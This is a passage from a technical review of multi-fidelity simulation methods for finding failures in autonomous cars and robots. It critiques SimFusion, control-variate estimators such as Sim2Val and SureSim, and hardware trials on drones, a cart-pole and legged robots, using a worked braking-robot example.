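Most of SimFusion's gain seems to come from mixing simulators, rather than from the classifier that chooses between them. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, because SimFusion beat a version that chose the simulator at random by 17 per cent for Autoware and 22 per cent for FrenetiX. But if these percentages refer to numbers of failures, the random version found about 36 failures per search on the highway task, compared with 16 for the target-only search and 44 for SimFusion. Random choice therefore accounts for about 20 of the 28 extra failures, and the Autoware figures divide in a similar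 way. Mixing may help because, as Sorokin and colleagues suggest, each simulator steers the search towards different scenarios, so a mixture explores more widely. A tester who can't do hundreds of paired runs might get much of the benefit by choosing between simulators at random.

SimFusion's failures were also more varied. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped them by features such as speed, braking and distance to other road users. SimFusion's failures covered 94, 100 and 88 per cent of the groups in the three tasks, compared with 60, 83 and 77 per cent for the target-only search. The surrogate-assisted search covered only 11 per cent of the groups in the pedestrian task, although it found twice as many failures there as the target-only search. These percentages don't account for any kind of failure that every method missed.

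### What the paired runs add to the bill

SimFusion made 3,085 target runs across all its searches, 31 per cent fewer than the 4,500 in the target-only searches. That count appears to leave out the 592 target runs in the paired data, which would cut the reduction to 18 per cent. It must also omit some of the reruns that confirmed failures, because the reported figures for SimFusion's pedestrian searches are 1,481 confirmed failures but only 1,447 target runs. The reduction is therefore below 18 per cent, and there may be none. SimFusion's main benefit is that it finds more failures in the same time.

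Collecting the paired data for Autoware took 7.4 hours. Spreading that over six searches raises SimFusion's time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the surrogate-assisted search including its own training. These times match the pedestrian task, where each search lasted three hours. With only one such search, SimFusion would need about 152 seconds per failure, compared with 142 for the target-only search, which needs no preparation. With two searches, SimFusion would need about 98 seconds. A tester who has to collect new pairs after every software update may never run enough searches to make up the collection time.

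### Conflicting figures for agreement

The paper is inconsistent about how often the simulators agreed and which kind of error was more common. Its text reports agreement of 78.5 per cent for Autoware and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, and says that missed failures were much more common than false alarms. But a footnote gives precision and recall for each system, from which all four outcomes can be calculated. These imply that agreement was higher for FrenetiX and that false alarms outnumbered missed failures.

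Two mix-ups of labels in the footnote would explain the conflict, one between the systems and one between precision and recall. The table shows the outcomes as the footnote prints them and after correcting both labels to match the text:

| System and version | Agreement | False alarms | Missed failures | Cheap passes that failed at the target level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, matching the text | 78% | 5% | 17% | 18% |
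| Autoware, footnote as printed | 62% | 24% | 13% | 18% |
| FrenetiX, matching the text | 62% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| FrenetiX, footnote as printed | 78% | 17% | 5% | 6% |

The text's version seems more likely, but checking it would require the original paired results. In either version, under 2 per cent of scenarios produced failures in both simulators, and at most a quarter of the cheap simulator's failures recurred at the target level, far below the rates in the tests with real vehicles.

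The conflict also affects how well the classifier seems to work. In the pedestrian task, its predictions of agreement were right 79 per cent of the time. If the Autoware simulators agree in 78.5 per cent of scenarios, always predicting agreement would be right almost as often. If the footnote is correct, the 78.5 per cent figure applies to FrenetiX, where the classifier's predictions of agreement were right 74 per cent of the time, less often than always predicting agreement would be. These comparisons are rough, because the Autoware figure combines two tasks and the 0.8 threshold should make the accepted predictions more reliable.

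### Passes that should have been failures

SimFusion reruns the cheap simulator's failures but not its passes. To check what this missed, Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the cheap simulator during the searches and ran them in the target simulator. In the pedestrian task, 20 per cent of them failed there, and in the highway task, 16 per cent did. They don't report the sample sizes.

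About 1,000 scenarios in the six pedestrian searches ran only in the cheap simulator. If the sample is representative, the searches missed up to 200 failures among them, in addition to the 1,481 they confirmed. Under the same assumption, the highway searches missed about 60 failures and confirmed 263.

A threshold of 0.8 allows errors of about this size, because it accepts the source simulator's result even when the classifier estimates almost a one in five chance that the target simulator would disagree. In the pedestrian task, the classifier used the seven most similar paired runs. If each run has an equal vote, the simulators must agree in at least six of them for the probability to exceed 0.8. The expected error rate is then at most one in seven, or 14 per cent, so the observed 20 per cent suggests that the classifier was somewhat overconfident. A likely reason is that the search moves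 towards dangerous scenarios, where the simulators disagree more often than they did in the paired data.

Sorokin and colleagues used the Youden index to choose a threshold of 0.8. This method picks the threshold that maximizes the share of agreements the classifier recognizes plus the share of disagreements it recognizes, giving both equal weight. A safety tester has reason to choose a higher threshold, because a missed failure does more harm than an unnecessary target run.

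Training the classifier to predict only missed failures would also make sense. SimFusion's classifier treats false alarms and missed failures as the same kind of disagreement, although the final reruns catch every false alarm. Sending likely false alarms to the target simulator stops them from misleading the search, but those runs might be more useful on scenarios where the cheap simulator may have missed a failure.

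The classifier also doesn't learn during the search. If none of the paired runs has a wet floor, it may confidently predict agreement there, and the search then accepts every wet-floor pass. An audit run could correct this mistake, but more searching wouldn't.

### Why discarding disagreements is dangerous

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for failures that don't depend on the choice of simulator. Their method, MultiSim, runs each scenario in two simulators and favours scenarios in which the car leaves its lane in both. They tested three lane-keeping networks and counted a failure as confirmed only if it recurred in all five reruns in a third simulator. On average, 70 per cent of MultiSim's failures passed this check, compared with 47 per cent of failures from single-simulator searches, which had to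 pass it in two other simulators.

They then added a classifier that predicts the probability of disagreement for each scenario and discards those above 0.7 without running them. The average number of confirmed failures per search rose from 23.0 to 25.3 for one network, from 15.5 to 15.8 for another and from 4.1 to 8.3 for the third. Most of the reported average gain of 38 per cent comes from the third network.

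The predicted disagreements lay between the road shapes on which the car failed and those on which it passed, so discarding them removes the scenarios near the boundary, which a tester needs to set a speed limit. This is reasonable when neither simulator is more trustworthy and the aim is a short list of reliable failures. It is a serious mistake when the aim is to find failures at one particular level, because every failure that the other level misses is a disagreement. In the braking example, a search that discarded all disagreements would discard every collision.

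## Correcting simulator results with a few target runs

Besides training a classifier, paired runs can help a tester estimate the robot's average result over all the conditions it will meet, such as its mean safety margin or its failure rate. Many simulations give a precise average that may be biased, while a few target runs give an unbiased but imprecise one. The method of control variates combines the two. It uses the simulated result as a control variate, which is a quantity that rises and falls with the one the tester wants and whose average is easy to find.

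### The estimator

The tester draws n scenarios at random and runs each at both levels, which gives target results Hᵢ and simulated results Lᵢ. Another k scenarios, drawn in the same way, run only in the simulator and give results L′ⱼ. The estimate of the target average is

(1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − βLᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βL′ⱼ

This is the plain average of the target runs, plus β times the difference between the two simulated averages. If the n paired scenarios happen to be easier than usual in simulation, the estimate moves down.

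Suppose the braking robot meets people at speeds spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s, and the three real trials are at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. Their average margin is 0.91 m, which is higher than the true average of 0.40 m because the trials cover only the slower half of the range. The kinematic simulator gives an average of 1.31 m at those three speeds and 1.07 m over many random ones. The best β here is 2.08, so the corrected estimate is 0.91 + 2.08 × (1.07 − 1.31), or about 0.4 m. The simulator's margins are much too large, but both simulated averages include this error, so it cancels on average when one is subtracted from the other.

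Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best coefficient and the variance that remains:

β = k/(n+k) × Cov(H, L)/Var(L)

variance = Var(H)/n × (1 − k/(n+k) × r²)

Var(H)/n is the variance from the target runs alone, and r is the correlation between the two levels. With unlimited simulator runs, the variance falls to 1 − r² times Var(H)/n, the same lower limit as in co-kriging. With a perfect simulator, n target runs give the same variance as n + k target runs would without it.

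The table applies the formula to 20 paired runs and 2,000 extra simulations. The last column shows the results when the tester has to estimate β from the same 20 pairs.

| Correlation r | Variance left | Target runs that 20 are worth, best β known | The same, β estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 101 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 27 | 24.5 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 20.5 | 19.4 |

The formula squares r, so a moderate correlation helps little. With a correlation of 0.5, even 2,000 simulations add the equivalent of only about seven target runs.

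The simulator result and the real result can be different kinds of quantity. To estimate the braking robot's failure rate, the tester can set H to 1 for a collision and 0 for a pass. The simulator's verdicts don't help because they are all passes, but its margins correlate at about −0.85 with the real verdicts, so 20 real trials give about as precise an estimate as 69 would without the simulator.

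### Estimating the coefficient from the same few runs

The last column of the table comes from a formula in *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) for normally distributed results and unlimited simulation. When the simulator is uninformative, the best β is zero, but an estimate from 20 pairs will almost never be exactly zero, and the error adds noise. Mani and colleagues show that the correction helps only if |r| exceeds 1/√(n − 2). For 20 pairs this threshold is 0.24, so if r is 0.15 the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

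The large loss at r = 0.9 is mostly avoidable. Their version divides the covariance among the 20 pairs by the variance of all the simulated results. Dividing instead by the variance of the simulated results in the same 20 pairs lets the errors in the covariance and variance partly cancel. By the standard formula for normal data, the 20 target runs then give an estimate about as precise as 99 target runs would without the correction.

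Using the same pairs to choose β and to estimate the precision of the result also makes the error bars too narrow. In a test on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labelled examples, the intervals contained the true average only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the labelled examples alone. To remove the bias, one can estimate β on half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. However, this raises the minimum correlation for 20 normally distributed pairs to 0.35.

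Rare failures cause a worse problem. If 1 per cent of scenarios fail, 20 target runs have an 82 per cent chance of containing no failures. Every H is then zero, so the estimated β is zero, and the method gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

### How many simulations to run

If a target run uses c times the resources of a simulated one, the allocation formula in *Sim2Val* implies that the best number of simulated runs per target run, counting the paired ones, is

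√c × r/√(1 − r²)

With c = 100, the optimal ratio is about 21 simulations per trial at a correlation of 0.9, but only 6 at 0.5. Running 2,000 simulations for 20 trials would make sense only if each simulation were extremely quick. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (Rex and Qian, 2026) gives similar closed-form formulas for more than two levels, provided that every scenario run at a higher level is also run at the lower ones.

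### Large savings in driving, almost none for a walking robot

Luo and colleagues report their best result for a real self-driving car. Their simulator rebuilds recorded drives from the car's sensor logs, replays the first 2 seconds, and then lets the driving software take over for 8 seconds. For 138 events at intersections, the real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulations cut the variance of the average distance by 83 per cent, which would have taken 807 real events without the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the equivalent would have been at most 919 real events. The near-perfect correlation is probably due largely to starting each simulation from a real recording, which a kinematic simulator with invented scenarios can't do.

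The same method barely helped on a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how far the robot's velocity strayed from the commanded velocity in 200 paired runs and 400 extra simulations. The correlation between paired results was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3 per cent.

They then trained a small neural network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching this result without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. Based on the published variances, the 200 tests gave the same precision as about 212 tests without simulation, a gain of 6 per cent. Some of this gain may not come from the simulator, because the network also received the command, which by itself may predict how well the robot tracks it.

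The method's guarantee covers only averages. If the tester fixes β in advance, the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. This requires all the scenarios, at both levels, to be independent random draws from the conditions the robot will meet. Luo and colleagues point out that testers tend to collect interesting or dangerous cases instead. The results of a failure search therefore can't go into the formula unless the tester reweights them, as BAMS does. A good average can also hide a serious fault. For example, the braking robot's average margin is 0.40 m, even though it collides at high speed.

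### Intervals that hold for a small number of trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) give a stronger guarantee in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, produces an interval that contains the true average with at least the chosen probability, for any number of trials and any shape of distribution. The scores must lie between known limits, such as 0 and 1. The tester must draw all the scenarios independently from one distribution and choose at random which to run on the robot.

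SureSim fixes β at 1, so it adds the average difference between real and simulated scores to the simulated average. This avoids estimating β, but a poor simulator can then make the estimate less precise than the real trials alone would. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the correction reduces the estimate's variance only when r is above 0.5.

The team tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations:

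| Control software | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| Same policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The correction almost halved the variance for the first policy but saved only about a quarter of the trials, because an interval with a guarantee has to allow for unlucky samples. In the last row, the robot nearly always succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict its few failures. Removing one difficult starting position was enough to make a useful simulator useless, which could also happen in tests of other robots that rarely fail.

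To raise the correlation without more real trials, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed at both levels and averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square. The averaging reduces the effect of luck in any single simulated grasp.

Their experiment doesn't fully satisfy the sampling condition. The paired trials used about 120 real objects, while the extra simulations used up to 2,100 objects from a separate online collection. For the general policy with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If the extra objects are harder than the ones the robot will meet, the corrected estimate of its real performance is about 0.05 too low, and the guarantee doesn't cover that error. Easier extra objects would make the robot look safer than it is.

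They also tested control-variate intervals like those in *Sim2Val* on artificial data with a known average. As the number of simulations grew, these intervals missed the true average more often than they should have in the cases where they were narrower than SureSim's. SureSim's wider interval is therefore the better choice for supporting a safety decision. *Sim2Val* is better suited to tracking progress during development, when an occasional miss does less harm.

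### Turning the correction into a search

An average doesn't tell the tester which scenarios fail. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, therefore apply the correction locally, to a small neighbourhood around each candidate scenario. Their search works as follows:

1. Run some random scenarios at the target level and train a surrogate, usually a neural network, on the results.
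2. Group the scenarios run so far into clusters. Shortlist the candidates that score highest on a coverage term, which favours scenarios far from every cluster or on the border between clusters.
3. For each shortlisted candidate, average the surrogate's predictions over nearby scenarios and correct this average with simulated results, using the formula for control variates.
4. Keep the candidates whose corrected prediction counts as a failure. Divide them into as many groups as there are runs in a batch, and run the one nearest the centre of each group at the target level.
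5. Retrain the surrogate on the new results and repeat until the budget runs out.

The batches save retraining after every run, and the grouping in step 4 stops a batch from repeating the same failure several times.

Step 3 uses the surrogate's predictions for H, whereas *Sim2Val* uses target runs. The correction reduces the variance of the local average but does not, on average, change the surrogate's prediction. Parashar and colleagues state that their method "does not reduce surrogate bias".

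Suppose the braking robot's surrogate was trained only on dry floors and predicts a margin of 0.49 m at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor, where the real margin is −0.08 m. The corrected prediction stays near 0.49 m however many simulations the tester adds. The coverage term may shortlist the wet-floor scenario because it is unlike anything run so far, but step 4 then discards it as a predicted pass.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias from estimates of averages. It trains a predictor on whatever data is available, measures the predictor's average error on target runs it hasn't seen, and adds that error back. The method doesn't need paired runs. In one test it combined 100 real trials of a block-stacking arm with 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy and 200 photographs of starting positions, and the variance was lower than with the real trials alone. In driving tests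 it reduced the variance by up to 38 per cent. But the unseen target runs must be drawn at random from the conditions of use, so runs that a search picked as likely failures don't qualify.

### What the corrected search found

Parashar and colleagues tried the search on four tasks, only one of which involved a physical robot:

| Task | Cheap level | Target level | Target runs per search | Repeats |
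|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan data) | Open-loop replay | Closed-loop simulation | 170 | 4 |
| Grasping a drink can | Photorealistic simulator | Same simulator with altered visuals and added noise | 70 | 3 |
| Detecting vehicles (KITTI data) | Synthetic copies of road images | Real road images | – | – |
| Following velocity commands | Simulated robot with a learned controller | Real Unitree Go2 with its built-in controller | 30 | 2 |

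In the driving task, a failure was a time to collision below 0.3 seconds. The search exposed a failure in 32 per cent of its runs, compared with about 27 per cent for BAMS and 23 per cent for random testing.

The low-fidelity simulator contributed little to these results. When the researchers set β to zero, so that the search did not use the simulator, the share of failures rose slightly, from 32 to 35 per cent. Coverage, which measures how far apart the failures were, fell from 0.98 to 0.95 overall and from 0.87 to 0.81 for the most severe failures. Both drops are about as large as the variation between repeats, so they are weak evidence that the simulator helped the search find more varied failures.

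Parashar and colleagues attribute this to a correlation of only about 0.15 between the simulated results and the surrogate's predictions in the regions where the car failed. On the same dataset, *Sim2Val* reports correlations of 0.43 and 0.79 for two measures of driving, each across a whole class of scenarios. The comparison is rough because the measures aren't all the same, but one would expect such a drop, since much of the correlation across a whole class can come from the contrast between easy and hard scenarios. Among the hard ones that contrast is gone, and the simulator may help little in predicting which of them end in a collision. A tester should therefore measure r among the dangerous scenarios before relying on a correction there.

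The low-fidelity level helps more in the vehicle-detection task, where the correlation is about 0.5. The full search exposed failures in 24 per cent of its runs, against 17 per cent without the synthetic images. With extra surrogate predictions in place of the synthetic images, the share was only 14 per cent, so the gain wasn't just from averaging more numbers. Removing the coverage term raised the share to 30 per cent or more but lowered the coverage score from 0.78 to 0.60 or less.

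In the grasping task, visual clutter caused most of the failures, and many occurred when the camera had shifted to one side. The search also found some failures that the low-fidelity simulator missed, where the robot grasped the can in that simulator but failed at the target level. Without the coverage term, the search did about as well as random testing.

On the real Go2, each scenario was a command that set forward, sideways and turning speeds. A run failed if the robot's velocity differed from the command by more than 70 per cent on average. After ten random runs, the search chose 20 more in batches of five. About 60 per cent of the runs failed, compared with 50 per cent for BAMS, and each figure varied by about 10 percentage points between the two repeats. The difference was clearer for severe failures, where the error was at least 100 per cent. These made up about 20 per cent of the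 runs, compared with none for BAMS. Two repeats are too few to show whether the search is better.

The test also provides little evidence of what simulation contributed. The simulated robot and the real one had different controllers, so a disagreement between them could come from the software as well as the physics. The researchers didn't repeat the hardware search without the simulator, as they did for driving. In the earlier velocity-tracking test in *Sim2Val*, the correlation was only 0.07 even with the same controller at both levels.

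The test area also contributed to many of the failures. The Go2 walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and fast commands took it to the edge, where its obstacle avoidance stopped it. That counted as a failure to follow the command, although stopping was the safe thing to do. The robot might have passed with the same commands in a larger room.

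## Running the trials on a physical robot

The boxes that marked out the Go2's test area also changed its results, and hardware trials involve many such compromises. A physical robot behaves slightly differently in each run, changes as it wears, needs somebody to reset it and may break when it fails. A simulator can return to exactly the same state before each run and crash repeatedly without harm.

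### Noise and repeated runs

Suppose the braking robot's stopping distance varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 cm. At 1.8 m/s the average margin is 0.15 m, and the robot hits the person about once in 700 runs. At 1.9 m/s the average margin is still positive, at 0.03 m, but the robot hits the person in 29 per cent of runs. A single trial at 1.9 m/s is therefore weak evidence, while one trial is enough at 1 m/s, where the margin is 0.95 m. Only scenarios whose margins lie within about two standard deviations of zero are worth repeating. For this robot, those are speeds from 1.84 to 2.0 m/s, or 8 per cent of the range.

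In their drone experiments, Ryou and colleagues flew each trajectory several times and accepted it only if every flight succeeded. Under such a rule, repeating a borderline scenario more times makes it more likely to fail, so it makes sense to record each result as well as the overall one. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) cites the high variance of robot trials as a reason to predict a distribution of outcomes for each trial.

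### Drift between sessions

Batteries run down, tyres wear and floors collect dust. Ryou and colleagues note that a drone's battery voltage drops under heavy current, so the motors can hold very high speeds only briefly. Whether the drone can fly a manoeuvre therefore depends partly on what it did just before.

A tester can look for drift by running the same demanding but safe reference scenario at the start and end of every session. Suppose wear reduces the braking robot's deceleration from 2 to 1.8 m/s². A reference run at 1 m/s loses only 3 cm of margin, which is less than the noise, but a run at 1.8 m/s loses 9 cm. Comparing the average of four runs at 1.8 m/s before the wear with the average of four after it would usually reveal the change. The change matters because it lowers the speed at which collisions begin from 1.92 to 1.85 m/s.

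Without reference runs, a surrogate can fit drift as if it were an effect of the scenario. If the slow trials are run in the morning and the fast ones in the afternoon, the effect of a fading battery looks like an effect of speed. Experimenters usually avoid this by shuffling the order of their trials. A search can't fully shuffle its trials because it picks each scenario based on earlier results.

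### Provoking failures without breaking the robot

Besides using a foam dummy, a tester can pad hard obstacles. The tester can also place an obstacle where the robot can detect it but not hit it, then use the robot's stopping point to calculate the margin. Any substitute may change what the sensors detect. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, the car that hit the dummy might have detected a real pedestrian sooner.

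Looking for the boundary between passing and failing puts less stress on the hardware than looking for the worst case. A braking robot that starts at 2.5 m/s hits the dummy at 1.8 m/s, while one that starts at 1.95 m/s hits it at only 0.4 m/s, with about 4 per cent of the energy. To find the boundary, a tester can raise the speed in small steps and stop at the first contact.

Slower versions of a dangerous scenario are also safer, but their results don't scale in proportion to speed. The braking robot needs 0.77 m to stop from 1.25 m/s and 2.31 m from 2.5 m/s, about three times as far at twice the speed. The distance it covers while reacting grows in proportion to speed, but its braking distance grows with the square of speed. Trials at two low speeds, such as 0.8 and 1.25 m/s, are enough to separate these two parts and predict the 2.31 m. But they would miss any effect that begins only at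 high speed, such as skidding.

Cutting a run short protects the robot but leaves the result unknown. If the tester cuts the power when the robot is 0.2 m from the dummy and still moving, it might or might not have stopped in time. The run shows only that the margin would have been below 0.2 m, so the surrogate should use that as an upper bound instead of counting the run as a failure.

Some failures are too dangerous to provoke even with a dummy. The tester can instead measure parts of the robot's behavior separately, such as how soon it detects a person and how far it travels after a stop command, and combine the results by calculation. This misses failures that arise only when the parts interact, so the target level for those has to be a simulator.

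### Tuning a real cart and pole

Marco and colleagues tried their two-level entropy search on a real machine, to tune a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The search adjusted two numbers in the controller's design. The score of each run combined the deviations from upright and centred with the motor effort, so lower was better. The simulator came from the machine's manufacturer. The team repeated the search ten times and compared it with ten searches that used only the machine:

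| | Simulator and machine | Machine only |
|---|---|---|
| Physical runs per search | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulated runs per search | 11.9 | 0 |
| Time per search, at 30 s and 1 s per run | 93 s | 105 s |
| Searches that found no stable controller | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The joint search used 23 per cent fewer physical runs but only about 11 per cent less time. Its greater advantage was reliability, because the simulator identified regions of unstable controllers before the search used the robot. Marco and colleagues also report that the joint search's controllers scored 33 per cent better on average, but that average probably includes the four failed searches, which would account for much of the difference.

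The counts don't appear to include the initial experiments that the team used to choose the model's settings. The method saved 0.8 physical runs per search, so three such experiments would cancel the savings from almost four searches. The robot was also unusually repeatable, with noise in a physical run of about 1 per cent of a good controller's score, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works on a noisy robot.

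A poor but stable controller kept the pole upright between trials and took over as soon as a trial ended or became unstable, so nobody had to reset the machine. This would also be useful in a failure search. Any unstable run received a fixed penalty score of 0.06, compared with 0.019 for the controller that one search selected. A fixed penalty is sensible for tuning, where all unstable controllers are equally useless, but in a failure search it would not record how far each run exceeded the limit.

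The stopping rule needs more caution. A search ended when the predicted score of the best controller had barely changed over three steps and the uncertainty in that prediction was fairly low. The model initially predicted that every untested controller would be unstable, with a score of 0.06. If the first few physical runs were all unstable, they would match this prediction, and the predicted scores would hardly change. The rule could then end the search before it found a stable controller, which may explain some of the four failures. A few comfortable passes could end a failure search too early in the same way. It seems better to fix the number of real trials in advance and stop early only because of damage or drift.

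### Finding the limits of a real drone

Ryou and colleagues wanted a drone to fly through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. A conventional planner finds a very smooth trajectory and then speeds up the whole flight until the drone can no longer follow it. Their search also changed how the drone divided its time between segments. The fastest flight lies on the boundary between flights the drone can follow and flights it can't, so the search had to locate part of that boundary, much as a safety tester must when setting a speed limit.

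The search relies on the pass-or-fail classifier that links a calculation of motor speeds, a detailed simulator and real flight. To choose the next run, it first looks for flights that would save time and seem likely to succeed. Among these, it picks the one with the highest value of

(time saved) × Φ(m − 3s)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the classifier's hidden function, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Subtracting 3s makes the rule cautious about flights unlike any already tried. A flight qualifies only if this cautious probability is at least 0.1 at the less trusted level, or 0.4 at the more trusted one. With s = 0.5, this means the ordinary predicted chance of success must be at least about 58 per cent at the less trusted level and 87 per cent at the more trusted one. The second threshold is stricter because a failed flight could endanger the drone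 and its surroundings.

If no flight qualifies, the rule instead explores the boundary by picking the flight and level with the lowest C|m|/s, which is small when the classifier's prediction of success or failure is uncertain. C is 1 at the less trusted level and 10 at the more trusted one, so a real flight must be much closer to the estimated boundary to be chosen over a simulation. Ryou and colleagues found that more frequent exploration led to many failed flights.

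A failure search can use the exploration rule almost unchanged, but it can't use the first rule as it stands, because that rule avoids the trials most likely to fail. A tester can keep the first rule's protection by basing the penalty on expected damage instead of expected failure. For example, a drone that strays 21 cm from its path in an empty room fails the 20 cm requirement without harming anything, but the same error beside a wall could destroy the drone.

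Although the method allows three levels, the experiments combined only two at a time. The tests without real flights joined the motor-speed calculation to the simulator:

| Test | Levels | Trajectories | Searches per trajectory | Reduction in flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two segments | Calculation and simulator | 1 | 20 | About 2% |
| Several segments | Calculation and simulator | 8 | 20 | 22% on average for one trajectory |
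| Real flights | Simulator and drone | 3 | 5 | Similar to the simulated results |

In the two-segment test, each search started with 400 calculations and 20 simulator runs, followed by 50 rounds. Each round allowed up to 20 calculations (50 for the longer trajectories) and ended with a simulator run. Ryou and colleagues set these limits because the rule sometimes chose calculations too many times in a row. MFBO-Drive's forced target runs address the same problem.

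Ryou and colleagues left the motor-speed calculation out of the flight tests because it saved little time compared with the length of a flight. They report a significant improvement from a limited number of flights but don't say how many, so the number of flights saved is unknown. In the 2021 journal version, they added courses with obstacles. MIT News, in *System trains drones to fly around obstacles at high speeds*, reports that the drone beat a conventionally planned one in every race on a real course, by up to 20 per cent.

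To get its starting flight data, the team found the fastest speed at which the drone could follow the conventional trajectory, then labelled slower versions as successes and faster ones as failures without flying them. A safety tester can do this only where slower is always safer. That may not be true in traffic, where a car that slows down can encounter a pedestrian it would otherwise have passed.

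A later study shows how many flights a harder version of the problem can require. Ryou, Wang and Karaman (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Re-planning*, trained a neural network to replan a flight whenever the waypoints moved. This time they did use all three levels:

| | Motor-speed calculation | Simulator | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per evaluation | 0.075 s | 2.3 s | About 2 min |
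| Evaluations for the initial data | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 500 |
| Evaluations during training | 23,040,000 | 1,440,000 | 1,800 |
| Total time, if run one after another | 500 hours | 930 hours | 77 hours |

Real flights made up only about 0.01 per cent of the evaluations, but the team couldn't spread them over a cluster of computers as it did with the simulations. The 500 initial flights came from 50 series of waypoints, each flown at ten speeds to find the fastest feasible one by repeatedly halving the speed range. Ten halvings may be more than is useful on a noisy robot. For the braking robot, 5 cm of noise in the margin corresponds to about 0.04 m/s near the boundary, and six halvings reach that precision.

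Training on real flights improved the result. In flight tests with unchanged waypoints, the network trained only on the two lower-fidelity levels was 1.69 per cent faster than the conventional planner, and the one also trained on real flights was 4.26 per cent faster. The first network had been 4.70 per cent faster in simulation, so it lost almost two thirds of its advantage on the real drone, though this comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of waypoints. Ryou and colleagues also report that the trained network still fails on some series of waypoints and has no performance guarantee.

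### A benchmark with two real rooms

Hossen and colleagues built a benchmark from trials of the TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, at three levels: in the simulator Gazebo, in a real room without obstacles, and in a real room with obstacles and narrow passages. The robot had to reach three places and then dock at its charger. The team tried 100 random combinations of 26 navigation settings at each level.

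The middle level, a real robot in an empty room, is useful for safety testing. The robot has its real motors, battery and wheels but little to hit, so a tester can learn about its braking and drift before adding obstacles. Tests at this level can't reveal failures that involve the obstacles themselves, such as a laser scanner that doesn't detect a glass door.

The results are less informative about how to divide real trials between levels, because the search methods never controlled the robot. Hossen and colleagues fitted a model to the 300 trials and scored each method on the model's predictions. On trials held back from the fitting, the model explained 73 to 84 per cent of the variation in time, energy and distance. A smooth fit can easily miss a failure that occurs in only a few of the 100 trials in the difficult room.

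The team calculated the collision-risk score from settings such as the top speed and the distance the robot should keep from obstacles. The same settings therefore get the same score in Gazebo and in either room, whether or not the robot hits anything, so the score can't substitute for observed collisions.

They also used a formula to assign an effort to each run, which makes one trial in the difficult room equal to 11 in the empty room or 47 in Gazebo. A ratio of 11 between the two rooms seems too high, since both trials need a charged robot and somebody to watch it. Even with these values, their method scored only 5 per cent better than a search method not designed for several levels of fidelity, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

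### Searching for failures on hardware

Few published studies use a simulator to help search for failures on a physical robot. Apart from the Go2 test, the clearest example is *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024). It tested a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and a small racing car that follows a winding path. Two numbers described each scenario. For the arm, they gave the block's starting position, and for the car, they gave the path's width and the car's speed.

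Their method looks for missed failures directly, by spending the real trials where the robot is expected to pass:

1. Simulate 900 evenly spaced scenarios at several noise levels and mark the region where the simulated robot fails.
2. Choose the first real trials outside that region. Favour scenarios that put the robot through a wide range of states, and spread them out.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the real results together with the simulated failures.
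4. Run the next real trial where this model predicts a pass, as far as possible from earlier trials. Refit the model and repeat.

The arm had 20 real trials, ten of them chosen in step 4, and the car had 30, also with ten in step 4. The team then ran another 20 random scenarios on each robot to check the predictions:

| Robot | Failures predicted, simulation only | Failures predicted, with real trials | Passes predicted, simulation only | Passes predicted, with real trials |
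|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 11% | 89% | 91% | 82% |
| Car | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the arm, these percentages imply that nine of the 20 random trials failed. The model based on simulation predicted one of these failures, and the model with real trials predicted eight. The sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for eight out of nine extends from 52 to almost 100 per cent, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

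The simulators missed failures for simple reasons. The arm's simulator treated the tip as a disc sliding on a table, so it didn't account for places the arm couldn't reach. The car's simulator left out sideways slip, which grows with speed, so the real car began to fail at a much lower speed than the simulated one. Slow trials alone would not have revealed this, because the real car behaves much like the simulated one at low speed.

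About half of the random scenarios failed on the real robots, so random testing would have found failures quickly too. Parashar and colleagues didn't compare their method with a Gaussian process fitted to real trials alone. Each scenario is described by only two numbers, so a Gaussian process fitted to 20 or 30 well-spread trials might have predicted the failures about as well without a simulator. The method never runs a real trial in the region where the simulator predicts failure, so it can't correct false alarms there. It also runs all the simulations first, so it doesn't choose between levels as it goes.

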